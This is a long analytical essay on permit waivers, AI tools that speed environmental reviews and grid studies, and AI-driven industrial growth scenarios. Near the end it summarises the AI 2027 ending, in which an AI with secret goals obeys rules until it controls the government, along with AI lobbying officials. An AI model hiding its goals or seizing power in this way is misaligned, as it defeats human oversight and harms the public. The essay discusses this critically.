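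A builder that counts only its own gains and losses would also accept too much risk. For society as a whole, the waiver becomes a net loss once it adds more than 7 percentage points to the chance of an accident ($350 million divided by $5 billion). The builder would pay only $1 billion of the damage, so it gains until the added risk reaches 30 points. Requiring insurance for the full cost of an accident would narrow that gap, if an insurer would sell it.

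A running turbine is certain to pollute, so applying the rule to Southaven requires only an estimate of the size of the harm. If each ton of NOx did $15,000 of damage to health, 8,600 tons would cost about $130 million a year. If half a gigawatt of computing brought in $10 billion a year and 2% of that was profit, the company would earn $200 million. On those assumptions, running the turbines without waiting was worth it overall, although the neighbors bore the harm. The calculation leaves out noise, formaldehyde and fine particles, and both the damage per ton and the profit are guesses.

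It also compares only two choices, running dirty turbines at once and waiting. Suppose xAI had instead fitted catalysts first, and this had delayed it by a month and cut emissions to the permitted rate. The company would have lost about $17 million of profit plus the price of the catalysts, and the neighbors would have avoided more than $120 million of damage a year. Unless the catalysts were very expensive or hard to get, this would have been better than either choice. A waiver that removes the wait but keeps the emission limit can often save most of the time with much less harm.

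### When the damage can't be undone

The rule treats the probability of harm as known, which it rarely is for a new technology. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, ask how fast society should adopt a technology that raises growth but might turn out to be dangerous. In their model, many sectors of an economy each choose when to switch to the new technology. If a disaster happens, some of those that have switched cannot go back. Their condition for switching resembles the waiver rule:

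yearly gain from switching > μ × λ × η × present value of the loss in a disaster

Here μ is the current probability that the technology is dangerous, λ is the yearly rate at which the disaster arrives if the technology is dangerous, and η is the chance that a sector can't switch back. If η were zero, a sector could adopt the technology as soon as it was more productive and stop using it when the disaster arrived.

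Waiting is valuable in this model because each year without a disaster makes it less likely that the technology is dangerous. In the model's example, society starts out believing there is a 20% chance that the technology is dangerous, in which case a disaster would take 20 years to arrive on average. After 20 years without one, the estimated chance falls to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%. The best path is therefore to adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later. Full adoption takes about 40 years if half of the sectors cannot switch back, a disaster causes damage of one to five times a sector's output, and the new technology grows by 2.6% a year.

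If it grows by 3.8%, full adoption takes almost 60 years. In the model, adoption is slower for a better technology because it does more damage when it goes wrong. Its benefits also lie further in the future, so a short delay loses little of their total value.

In the model, companies adopt the technology too early because they count only their own share of the damage, as the builder does in the table above. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing each sector for the damage it ignores. Where that is impractical, regulators could leave low-risk uses alone and delay the most dangerous ones for a fixed time. In construction, that would mean waiving review for familiar, reversible projects first.

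Acemoglu and Lensman stress that nobody knows the right values to put in their model, so the 40 and 60 years are not forecasts. They also assume that society learns at the same speed however little it builds. If the dangers of a new kind of plant show up only once some plants are running, society would learn less by waiting, and building a few under close watch would be better. They add that faster adoption can be best if rules can prevent the misuse itself. The case for waiting also depends on the damage being permanent. It is strong for waste like Hanford's, still in its tanks 80 years later, and much weaker for a turbine on a trailer, which stops polluting when it is switched off.

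## Can AI shorten reviews and studies without a waiver?

AI can save time on environmental reviews and grid studies without a waiver of any rule. The savings measured so far are on single tasks, such as sorting comments or repeating a calculation. There is no good evidence yet that whole reviews or grid connections finish much sooner. Similar tools also make it easier to object to a project, which could offset some of the time saved.

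How much AI can help depends on what a project is waiting for.

| Part of institutional delay | Example | Can cheaper analysis shorten it? |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis and drafting | Writing an impact statement | Yes, except where someone has to collect data outdoors |
| Waiting for an official's attention | An application in a pile | Yes, if the tools save more work than they create |
| Periods fixed by law | Time to comment or sue | No |
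| Disagreement among people | A dispute over a route | Only where the dispute is about facts |

AI could help an agency finish before a legal deadline, but it can't shorten a waiting period fixed by law. An American agency has up to two years to complete an environmental impact statement, and with better tools it could finish in one year. Opponents would still have 150 days to sue. AI may not shorten disagreements either. Software might have compared routes for the SunZia line near the missile range in an afternoon, but the Defense Department would still have had to accept one.

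### What PermitAI has saved so far

PermitAI is a set of tools for environmental reviews that the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a government research center, is developing for the US Energy Department. The laboratory's *PermitAI* gives results for three tasks. Searching a library of more than 140,000 old review documents made research about 50% more efficient. Software that sorts and summarizes public comments cut the time needed for that work by an average of 94% across more than ten trials. Drafting got at most about 15% faster. An outside check would be useful, because the laboratory produced these figures and is looking for commercial partners.

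The 94% applies to sorting comments, which comes before answering them. If sorting takes 100 hours and answering takes 300 (invented figures), the software cuts the total from 400 hours to 306, or by less than a quarter.

The drafting figure has the most supporting evidence. *DraftNEPABench*, by Acharya, Lakha and colleagues, tested three AI agents on 102 tasks based on published impact statements. For each task, the agents received the documents they needed to write one section. The original sections averaged about 1,300 words. AI models scored the drafts from 1 to 5, where 3 meant partially correct and 4 meant mostly correct.

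| Agent | Accuracy | Clarity | Overall | Minutes per draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | 3.5 | 4.5 | 3.8 | 12 |
| Codex CLI (OpenAI) | 2.9 | 4.2 | 3.3 | 8 |
| Gemini CLI (Google) | 2.6 | 3.9 | 2.9 | 14 |

Every agent's drafts scored at least a point higher for clarity than for accuracy. Human experts checked 25 of the tasks and gave Claude Code an overall score of 4.1, but they saw only the draft that the AI judges had rated best out of five. The agents ran on 2025 models, and Acharya and colleagues say that newer ones might do better.

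OpenAI (2026), which helped design the test, reports that the experts think agents could save one to five hours per subsection. If the five hours and the 15% describe the same subsection, it takes about 33 hours to write, and 28 of those hours remain even if an agent produces a draft in ten minutes. Much of the remaining work is presumably reading, checking and correcting.

OpenAI expects approval times for federally reviewed projects to fall "from months to weeks." The 15% saving in drafting time doesn't support a reduction that large. The typical environmental impact statement takes 26 months. If drafting took half of that, a 15% saving would cut about two months, and even instant drafting would leave 13 months.

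The cost of an EIS also suggests that drafting is a small part of the wait. The scientist who leads PermitAI told Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (2024) that an EIS usually takes two to four years and costs $100,000 to $1 million. At an assumed $100 an hour, that pays for 1,000 to 10,000 hours of work. Five people could do 10,000 hours in a year, so much of the two to four years is probably spent waiting for somebody to act.

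### Grid studies in days instead of months

The largest measured saving comes from MISO, which runs the grid across much of the Midwest and part of the South. It automates the first phase of its cluster studies with SUGAR, software from Pearl Street Technologies. FERC commissioner David Rosner wrote that the software took 10 days to reproduce a study that had taken nearly two years by hand, with "largely similar results," according to pv magazine USA's *Grid operator PJM enters collaboration to streamline interconnection applications* (2025). ESIG's *Speeding up Interconnection Studies* (2025) reports a 99.2% match with earlier analysis.

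Repeating a study is easier than doing it the first time, because engineers have probably already collected and corrected the data. The match also shows only that the software agrees with the old method. Planning studies failed to predict the loss of data center load in Virginia, for example, and a faster study with the same assumptions would have missed it too. Even a 1% mismatch can matter to a developer if it includes the overload that requires a new transformer.

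The federal timetable for cluster studies allows 150 days each for the main study and the restudy. If each took 10 days instead, the timetable would shrink from about 19 months to about 10 months. Most of the remaining time would go to the application window, discussions with developers and the detailed equipment study. The developer would then have to wait for any network upgrades.

Fast studies might also reduce the speculative requests that developers file to find out what a connection will cost, because developers could test several sites privately instead. MISO posts its models for developers, who can get help from Pearl Street to run their own studies.

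It will be hard to tell how much of any improvement comes from the software. Huq reported that MISO planned an annual cap on the size of its queue at the same time as the automation, and a smaller queue is quicker to study. SPP has cleared its backlog, but Grid Strategies' *Generator Interconnection Interim Progress Report* credits a more efficient process as well as automation. SPP (2025) reported that it had analyzed 340 GW of proposed generation since 2022, six times its peak demand. Projects totaling just over 30 GW, less than 10% of the capacity studied, had signed agreements.

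PJM uses AI at an earlier step, to check whether applications are complete. Latitude Media's *Tapestry is using AI to help PJM clear its interconnection backlog* says that the tool, HyperQ from Google's sister project Tapestry, gets through applications of up to 6,000 pages in minutes instead of the usual weeks. PJM has not yet measured how the tool affects the whole process, but its *Over 700 New Generation Projects Accepted Into First Cycle* (2026) says it will evaluate HyperQ during the current cycle. Faster checks would not help the roughly 54 GW of projects that have already finished PJM's studies. According to PJM, their timing now depends on permits, suppliers and financing.

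### Why a small saving can shorten a long queue

In England, the government is testing a tool that summarizes planning applications and gives officers a first assessment. The planning ministry's *Using AI to support planning decisions* (MHCLG Digital, 2026) sets a target of cutting decision times for home extensions and similar work from eight weeks to four. Inside Housing's *Government unveils two new AI tools to help modernise England's planning system* reports that three councils are testing the prototype and that a qualified officer will approve every assessment. Home alterations are much simpler than power plants, but they make up nearly 70% of applications, so faster decisions on them could free officers for larger projects.

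Saving a little of each official's time can shorten the wait by much more. In the simplest model of a queue, where applications arrive at random and need varying amounts of work,

average time in the office = 1 / (applications it can handle per month − applications that arrive per month)

An office that can handle 10 applications a month and receives nine takes an average of one month to process each one. If AI raises its capacity by 15%, to 11.5 applications a month, the average falls to about 12 days.

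The gain can disappear just as quickly. If the government cut 13% of the staff in response to the new tool, capacity would return to 10 and the average wait to a month. The same would happen if each application took 15% more work.

### What AI can't supply

Some of the analysis in a review depends on fieldwork. A survey of nesting birds has to take place while they nest, so a developer who misses the spring may have to wait a year. An agency could waive the survey, but AI can't produce the missing observations. AI can help a developer work out earlier which surveys to book, and cheap sensors may reduce the number of site visits.

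Errors are another limit, because an official who can't trust a draft has to check all of it. In *Beyond the hype*, a presentation to environmental professionals, Schramm (2026) warned that agencies were already receiving machine-written reports with fabricated citations, but named no case. Documented examples come from other fields. South Africa withdrew a draft AI policy in which at least six of 67 sources did not exist, according to iAfrica's *South Africa Joins Growing List of Governments Embarrassed by AI Hallucinations*. In a report by the EU's cybersecurity agency, 26 of 492 footnotes were wrong, and a reviewer would have had to check all 492 to be sure of finding them.

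The agency remains responsible for its decision whoever drafts the review. Beveridge & Diamond's *Using AI in NEPA Analysis and Permitting* reports that an Interior Department order requires a "human in the loop," and predicts that opponents will use an agency's reliance on AI against it in court. Saren (2025), in *Using AI in NEPA Review*, argues that judges may be especially likely to reject an AI-assisted review if nobody can trace its reasoning. Under the permitting law of December 2026, the approval stays in force even if a court rejects the review. That protects the time saved, but it also gives agencies and developers less reason to check the draft properly.

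### Objections for £45

Residents can now get AI help too. Objector, a British website, sells "policy-backed objections in minutes" for £45, according to eWeek's *How AI Is Fueling a New Wave of Nimbyism*. Its co-founder Hannah George says it checks for valid grounds before anyone pays and discourages mass-produced letters, as Guildford Society's *Planning* reports. She has a fair case, because most neighbors could not hire the consultants and lawyers that developers have long been able to hire. For residents who learn of a gas plant late, a tool that can explain the application in an evening may be the only practical way to respond in time.

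But the volume of objections is growing. A British council lawyer's typical complaint file, which can include planning objections, used to be about two pages long and is now often 20, according to Media Drum World's *AI clog* (2026). Councils get no extra money to read the longer files. *AI In Planning Casework* (Haycock, 2026) reports that AI-written submissions on major infrastructure are extremely long and contain factual errors. Many neighbors who would once have signed one letter can now each send a slightly different version.

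The clearest case of delay to an energy project comes from Estonia, where the municipality of Põhja-Pärnumaa received very long, apparently machine-written submissions while planning wind farms. Its head, Madis Koit, told ERR News (*Courts, local government being inundated with sometimes comedic AI-generated submissions*) that officials could not proceed until they had answered "hundreds and hundreds" of questions, and that other work stopped. His account gives no estimate of how many months this added.

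Applicants also cause some of the extra reading. North Norfolk's council warns that "AI-driven bulking" of planning documents can make decisions harder, according to Forecourt Trader's *Council warns artificial intelligence can hinder planning applications*.

Officials can use AI to summarize submissions, but a summary doesn't settle whether an objection is right. Britain's Planning Inspectorate, which examines large infrastructure projects, has tried to limit the volume of submissions without stopping people from making them. Since September 2026, its guidance has required people who use AI to say where they used it, what they checked and that they accept responsibility for its accuracy. For major projects, examiners can reject submissions that don't disclose the use of AI.

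More objections do not necessarily lead to more lawsuits, and nobody seems to have measured whether AI has increased the number of planning cases in court. In the United States, AI could lead to more lawsuits by making it easier to write the detailed comment that a NEPA claim now requires, but opponents must also allege direct harm, which AI can't supply. Schramm points out that AI can also find contradictions across a whole review, which opponents could use to prepare a lawsuit. An agency that ran the same check before publishing could fix the contradictions first.

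### How much time could AI save with the rules in force?

Suppose a 26-month review consists of the parts below, done one after another. The split is invented because nobody has published a real one. The AI column assumes much better tools than those tested so far.

| Part of the review | Months now | Months with very capable AI |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis and drafting at a desk | 8 | 2 |
| Field surveys | 5 | 5 |
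| Waiting for officials | 6 | 2 |
| Periods fixed by law | 3 | 3 |
| Disagreement | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 26 | 16 |

AI saves 10 months here without a waiver. If it also made objections easier to raise, and that doubled the time spent on disagreement, it would save only six months. Either way, the project finishes sooner only if the review is on the critical path.

An engineering advance can therefore reduce institutional delay even if a government won't suspend its rules. It can shorten the part of a review that consists of work, while the surveys, comment periods and arguments continue. It also makes a waiver less valuable, since abolishing this review would save 26 months today but only 16 once officials had the better tools.

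## Which accelerations in AI scenarios depend on governments waiving rules?

Scenarios of fast growth after advanced AI depend on governments waiving rules mainly when they involve building factories, mines, power plants and the like on new sites. Their early steps, such as using AI to run existing factories better, depend more on technology and equipment. Most of the scenarios mention regulation, but none includes approval time in its estimate of how fast robots would multiply.

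### Five accounts of a fast build-out

*AI 2027*, a month-by-month story that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, has two endings, and governments waive rules in both. In the ending where the AI race continues, the United States and China create special economic zones in 2028 to speed up their military build-up. An AI plans production there, and "red tape is waived." By the end of the year the zones make a million new robots a month. This robot economy would double in about a year on its own, and trade with human companies makes it grow faster.

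In the other ending, the leading developer slows down to make its AI safer, but both countries still create zones. American factories make about a million cars a month, and Kokotajlo and colleagues suppose that converting a tenth of those factories might yield 100,000 robots a month. They project a million robots a month by mid-2028, counting vehicles and factory machines as well as humanoids. In an appendix, they guess that AI managers could convert factories about five times faster than governments did in the Second World War. Some rules still apply, so new medicines move through the Food and Drug Administration at an "excruciatingly slow" speed.

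Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, estimates that robots and their factories would initially take about a year to double their own number (the "robot doubling time"). One of the paper's two methods starts from American manufacturing, which in 2022 produced value equal to about half the value of its buildings and machines. At that rate, manufacturing would need about two years to reproduce itself, and better management by AI might cut that to a year or less.

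The other estimate starts with a robot that costs $100,000 and does the work of six laborers who earn $40,000 a year each, so it would earn back its cost in five months. But the number of robots can only double that fast if builders finish new factories in weeks rather than the usual one to two years, so Davidson and Hadshar lengthen the estimate to between one and two years. They then shorten it to about a year, because AI would also replace the human planning and design that today's robot prices include. They think that as robots get cheaper to make, doubling could eventually take days or weeks, as it does for fruit flies and rats.

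Neither calculation includes any time for approvals. Davidson and Hadshar name regulation once and "human bottlenecks" twice as things that could slow growth, but don't say by how much. Today's prices include some of what companies spend on complying with rules, but not the time compliance takes. Davidson and Hadshar call their work a rough research note, and in one place they put the initial doubling time at "a few years" instead of one year.

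Leopold Aschenbrenner discusses rules much more directly in *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, part of his 2024 monograph *Situational Awareness*. He projects that a single AI training cluster could need 100 GW by about 2030, more than a fifth of current American electricity production, and proposes to power it with gas. This would take about 1,200 new wells, which 40 rigs could drill in 10 months at three wells a month each. He concludes that the barriers to building in the United States are "entirely self-made." If the country won't use gas, he asks for broad deregulation.

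Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, takes a middle position in *Machines of Loving Grace*. The essay lists five things that limit what intelligence can achieve, including "constraints from humans," such as laws and habits. Amodei expects these limits to slow AI a great deal at first and less later, as AI finds ways around them. He blames regulation or misplaced fear for holding back nuclear power, supersonic flight and even elevators. The essay is mainly about health, poverty and government, but its argument also applies to construction.

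The most cautious numbers come from Epoch AI's *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026). The paper assumes that demand for robots jumps at the end of 2027 and that ordinary human managers run the expansion. The world made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025. Denain and Rivière consider a rate of 1.5 to 3 million a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible. They discuss limits from factories and from the supply of reducers, the precision gears in a robot's joints, but not from permits. Current reducer output would be enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year.

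### What each step needs

| Step | Source | What it needs | Does the source mention rules? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI directs human workers and raises physical output about tenfold | Davidson and Hadshar | New technology; perhaps changes to labor and privacy rules | Yes, with no duration |
| Car factories switch to making robots | *AI 2027* | New technology and more supply | Yes, but it calls the bottleneck physical |
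| Zones make a million robots a month | *AI 2027* | New technology, more supply and a waiver | Yes, without listing the rules |
| Factories make 5 to 10 million humanoids a year by 2030 | Denain and Rivière | Better robots and more supply | No |
| Robots double in about a year | Davidson and Hadshar | New technology and more supply; faster administration or a waiver once growth needs new sites | Yes, with no duration |
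| Robots double in days or weeks | Davidson and Hadshar | New technology, and approval of whole areas in advance | Yes, with no duration |
| Gas plants supply a 100 GW cluster | Aschenbrenner | More turbines; faster administration for plants and pipelines | Yes, as the main obstacle |
| Biologists make major discoveries ten times faster | Amodei | New technology; faster trials before patients benefit | Yes, as one limit of five |

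Converting a car factory probably needs the fewest new approvals of any construction in the table, because the site already has its land, its grid connection and many of its permits. Denain and Rivière estimate that converting an American car plant would take 6 to 10 months, against two years or more for a new factory in most Western countries. This speed matters a lot to *AI 2027*, whose million robots a month is 750 times the world's output of humanoids in 2025, or more than nine doublings. The comparison is loose, because the million includes other machines, but it shows that conversion replaces years of steady growth.

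Converting car factories soon reaches a limit, though. If a tenth of the country's car factories can make 100,000 robots a month, as the scenario assumes, making a million a month would take all of them. To make more, the zones need new buildings, foreign factories or much better machines, and waivers start to matter if they put up new buildings.

A zone also helps only with what happens inside it. Kokotajlo and colleagues expect their robot economy to use existing mines at first and then open new ones, including on the seabed. If a government waives permits for factories but not for mines, power lines and ports, growth will slow to the pace of whichever of these takes longest to approve.

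Aschenbrenner's figures don't support his claim that the barriers are entirely self-made. He concedes that building enough turbines would be harder than drilling the wells, and he assumed combined-cycle plants take about two years to build, roughly half the current time. Turbines for 100 GW would use up more than three years of GE Vernova's planned output. Fortune (2026) reported that he now runs a multibillion-dollar hedge fund with large bets on power generation, which gives him a financial interest in the subject.

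### How a year of approval changes exponential growth

If robots and their factories double every year, there are 32 times as many after five years. If every new generation of factories first waits a year for approval, and nobody builds during the wait, each cycle takes two years and the total grows only about 5.7-fold. In general,

growth = 2^(T / (d + a))

where T is the number of years, d is the doubling time without approvals and a is the approval wait in each cycle.

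| Approval rule | Growth after 5 years | Growth after 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| No wait | 32-fold | 1,024-fold |
| One year in every cycle | 5.7-fold | 32-fold |
| One year, once, for all future sites | 16-fold | 512-fold |
| Officials can approve only as many factories a year as existed at the start | 6-fold | 11-fold |

If the authorities approve enough land in advance, builders wait for approval only once. They reach every milestone a year late, but the growth rate stays the same. A long review of a whole zone could therefore reduce growth much less than a short review of each factory.

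Companies could get part of this benefit without a zone by applying for their next sites while they build the current ones. Approval could then take somewhat longer without delaying construction. But companies would need to know a year ahead what they were going to build, and the permit office would have to handle twice as many applications each year as the year before. An office with a fixed staff can't do that, so in the last row of the table growth becomes linear instead of exponential, even though the office spends no longer on each application. AI could help by letting each official handle more applications.

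A fixed approval delay also takes up a larger share of each doubling as the technology improves. Davidson and Hadshar expect robots to double between one and five times before the growth rate doubles. Suppose it takes three doublings. If the first three take a year each, the next three take six months each and the three after that take three months each, robots multiply 512-fold in five years and three months. Adding a year of approval to each doubling stretches this to 14 years and three months. Approval then takes up half of each of the first three doublings and 80% of each of the last three. If every new generation of factories had to wait even two months for approval, robots could not double in days or weeks.

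The growth would also run into property rights. Davidson and Hadshar calculate that 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth could power 100 trillion humanoid robots. If solar panels turned a quarter of the light into electricity, they would have to cover a fifth of the planet to supply that power, an area equal to about two thirds of its land. Most governments would face much stronger resistance to that than to a few industrial zones.

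### What the doubters say about rules

Few people who doubt these scenarios base their doubts on permits alone. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is a normal technology whose largest effects will take decades. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan lists speed limits at every stage between an invention and its widespread use. These include laws and norms, but also learning curves, safety and the time organizations need to change how they work. If he is right, a government that waived every rule would remove only one of several limits.

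In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, one participant expects 10 to 20 years between the first fully capable humanoid and 100 million or more affordable ones. The same speaker points to Waymo, whose driverless taxis work but will take years to spread, partly because factories and regulatory approval take time. This forecast is closer to the optimists' view than it sounds, because going from 16,000 humanoids a year to 100 million takes between 12 and 13 doublings, or more than 12 years even if output doubles every year. The two sides differ mainly over whether converting factories can skip the early doublings and whether the later ones speed up.

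Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, then at Epoch AI, reviewed nine objections to explosive growth from AI in 2023, including regulation. They thought most of the nine were unlikely to be decisive, but they considered the strength of the regulatory response an important open question. Rules could prevent explosive growth in one country much more easily than they could prevent it everywhere, which would require every large economy to keep its rules in force at the same time. A single country that waived its rules could grow explosively even if the others did not.

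Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024) agrees with much of Amodei's essay but expects slower progress because it considers legal and institutional limits more binding than he does. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* wrote that if Amodei expected people to hold progress back deliberately, he should say so. Amodei has since told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI will spread faster than any earlier technology but that "it still has its limits." He gave the example of COVID vaccines, which took a year and a half to reach everyone.

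Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* distinguishes bottlenecks that slow AI itself, such as a shortage of computing power, from those that slow its effects on the economy, such as factory construction and regulation. Construction permits mostly slow the economic effects, except where they delay data centers. A country with strict rules could therefore have extremely capable AI and still build power plants at nearly the old speed.

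### Would governments waive the rules?

Military rivalry is the motive for waiving rules in *AI 2027*, and it is probably the strongest one. Few legislators would want to defend permit delays when a rival country has a robot army. IFP's *Special Compute Zones* already makes a similar argument, citing cheap power and trillion-dollar state funds in the Middle East and the $140 billion that the Bank of China has committed to AI infrastructure. European governments suspended parts of their permit rules within a year of Russia's invasion of Ukraine, so democracies can act quickly when their security is threatened.

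Competition among American states also encourages faster approvals. Contrary Research's *Mapping the Shadow Grid* finds that state rules on private power plants are diverging and that developers are concentrating in states where it is easier to build. SemiAnalysis estimates that opening a 400 MW data center even six months early is worth billions of dollars, and a state can compete for that money by approving projects sooner.

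Voters are pushing governments to be stricter. In August 2025 the city of St. Charles, Missouri, stopped accepting new data centers for a year after residents objected to a project near the city's water wells. That November, Georgia voters angry about power bills replaced two Republican members of the commission that sets electricity rates with Democrats. In the 2026 midterms Texas elected Gina Hinojosa, who had promised a data center moratorium. These disputes were about ordinary data centers, and robot factories that also threatened people's jobs would probably meet more resistance.

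Kokotajlo and colleagues do include public anger in their scenario. The leading AI company has a net approval rating of −35% in July 2027, and the White House knows AI is unpopular but presses on because it fears losing to China. A president might make that choice, but opponents would still have many other places to block a project, because states control most of the land, water and electricity that a zone needs.

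Congress left the permits themselves in place when it passed the permitting law of December 2026, which suggests how far it will go in peacetime. Partial waivers for AI infrastructure therefore look likely, and some already exist. A waiver covering factories, mines, power plants and power lines together, across federal and state law, seems unlikely without a war or something that feels like one.

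### The mixed record of special economic zones

Governments have a lot of experience with special zones. In 2019 UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, counted nearly 5,400 in 147 economies. The most famous success is Shenzhen, which became a zone in 1980. By official figures, its economy grew by an average of 20.7% a year until 2019, doubling about every 3.7 years. That is extraordinary for a city but far slower than the one-year doubling in the robot scenarios. Shenzhen also had cheap labor and bordered Hong Kong, a rich city with a port, so its rules don't account for all of its growth.

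Most zones do much less well. Susanne Frick, Andrés Rodríguez-Pose and Michael Wong used satellite images of lights at night to measure growth in 346 zones in 22 countries, and found in 2019 that it was hard to sustain. Building can also be slow when permission is not the obstacle. Saudi Arabia gave its planned region of Neom a special legal status and a huge budget, but Bloomberg reported in 2024 that officials expected to finish only 2.4 km of its 170-km city by 2030.

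Zones can also lose their privileges. Honduras passed a law in 2013 that allowed zones with their own regulations and courts. Its congress repealed the law in 2022, and its supreme court ruled the zones unconstitutional in 2024. The company behind Próspera, the best-known of them, is claiming more than $10 billion from the country. An investor who needs ten years to recover the cost of a factory has to consider whether the waiver will last that long.

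Ordinary zones must attract companies and workers from elsewhere, whereas robots could supply the labor in a robot zone. The record of ordinary zones might therefore be a poor guide to how fast a robot zone could grow, though it is still fair evidence of whether governments keep their promises to investors.

### Do authoritarian states have an advantage?

The gap in construction times looks large. Denain and Rivière think a robot factory could take 6 to 9 months to build in China if money were no object, based partly on Tesla's Shanghai plant, which went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. If construction time alone set the doubling time, nine-month cycles would give about 100-fold growth in five years, and two-year cycles would give 5.7-fold. In one branch of *A 2032 Takeoff Story*, a scenario on LessWrong, China wins a war fought largely with robots because its industry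 grows faster.

But only part of the gap comes from rules. Both construction times mostly exclude the wait for the main permits, and China also has experienced crews and longer working hours. Denain and Rivière add that China's suppliers, assemblers and customers are in the same industrial clusters, which lets them improve designs quickly. A Western government wouldn't create such clusters by copying China's permit system.

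Authoritarian governments also give way to protest sometimes. In 2007 residents of Xiamen, in southeastern China, marched against a planned chemical plant, and the authorities moved it to nearby Zhangzhou, where it had explosions in 2013 and 2015. A state with few independent checks can start a project faster but may find its mistakes later, as with the signaling equipment at Wenzhou. A leader with the power to waive every rule can also stop projects.

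An authoritarian state's main advantage is probably that it can approve land, power, mines and transport in a single decision. Advance approval of this kind leaves the growth rate unchanged. Democracies can give the same approval by passing a law, as Congress did for the border, but only if a majority supports it.

### Could AI persuade officials or go around them?

Kokotajlo and colleagues describe an AI that lobbies the government to remove bureaucratic obstacles for its developer, gives politicians unusually good advice and trades favors, but doesn't rely on mind control. They argue in an appendix that the scenario would still work if the AI were no better at politics than a typical corporate lobbyist. AI companies already lobby for such changes. Anthropic has asked the government to lease military and Energy Department land for data centers, which would avoid state and local zoning. It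 has also asked the government to have options for requiring grid connections where national security depends on them.

Persuasion works best where one person can decide. Suppose a zone needs the consent of five bodies, such as Congress, a state legislature, a county, a water authority and a court, and each has an 80% chance of agreeing. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all five agree is only 33%. An AI that raised each body's chance of agreeing to 95% would raise the combined chance to 77%. But opponents would have AI too, and an official whom AI persuades may lack the legal power to act.

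Developers often find it easier to avoid an authority than to persuade it. Some generate their own power instead of waiting for a grid connection, or build in another state because they dislike the rules in the first. A capable AI could search thousands of laws for exemptions and compare every possible site. Amodei suggests that AI might help create new jurisdictions with less bureaucracy for medical trials, and someone could try the same for factories. But the lawsuit over xAI's turbines in Southaven shows the risk of relying on exemptions.

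Breaking rules is different from having governments waive them. Amodei writes that an AI with the right values wouldn't want to break the law. In the *AI 2027* ending where the race continues, an AI with secret goals of its own mostly follows the rules until it controls the government. It then has "little trouble getting permission" to cover the remaining land with factories. A forecaster who assumes that the rules won't matter because AI will be powerful enough to ignore them is forecasting a takeover, and should say so.

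### How to state a forecast that depends on a waiver

A useful forecast names the waiver it needs. It should say which authority has to act, by when, for which projects, and whether the waiver covers power and materials as well as factories. It should then give two probabilities, one with the waiver and one without. For example:

"If Congress exempts robot factories in named zones, and the mines and power plants that supply them, from federal and state permits by the end of 2028, there is a 40% chance that robot output grows 16-fold in the following five years. If it doesn't, the chance is 15%."

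Multiplying by the chance of the waiver gives the overall forecast:

P(fast growth) = P(waiver) × P(fast growth with waiver) + P(no waiver) × P(fast growth without waiver)

With a 30% chance of the waiver, the combined forecast is 0.3 × 40% + 0.7 × 15%, or 22.5%. With a 60% chance, it is 30%. These numbers are invented, but stating the probability and the two forecasts separately lets two people find out whether they disagree about the politics of the waiver or about what robots can do. If a scenario gives only a growth rate, as *The Industrial Explosion* does, readers can't tell which of the two conditional forecasts it is.

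The gap between 40% and 15% also overstates what the waiver itself would achieve. Congress is more likely to pass such a law if the robots already work well or if a rival is building them fast, and robots that work well would grow faster under any rules. A legislator deciding whether to support a waiver needs an estimate that holds the technology fixed. In the approval table, when the robots take one year to double, removing a one-year wait from every cycle raises five-year growth from 5.7-fold to 32-fold. If they took five years to double, the same waiver would raise it from about 1.8-fold to 2-fold.
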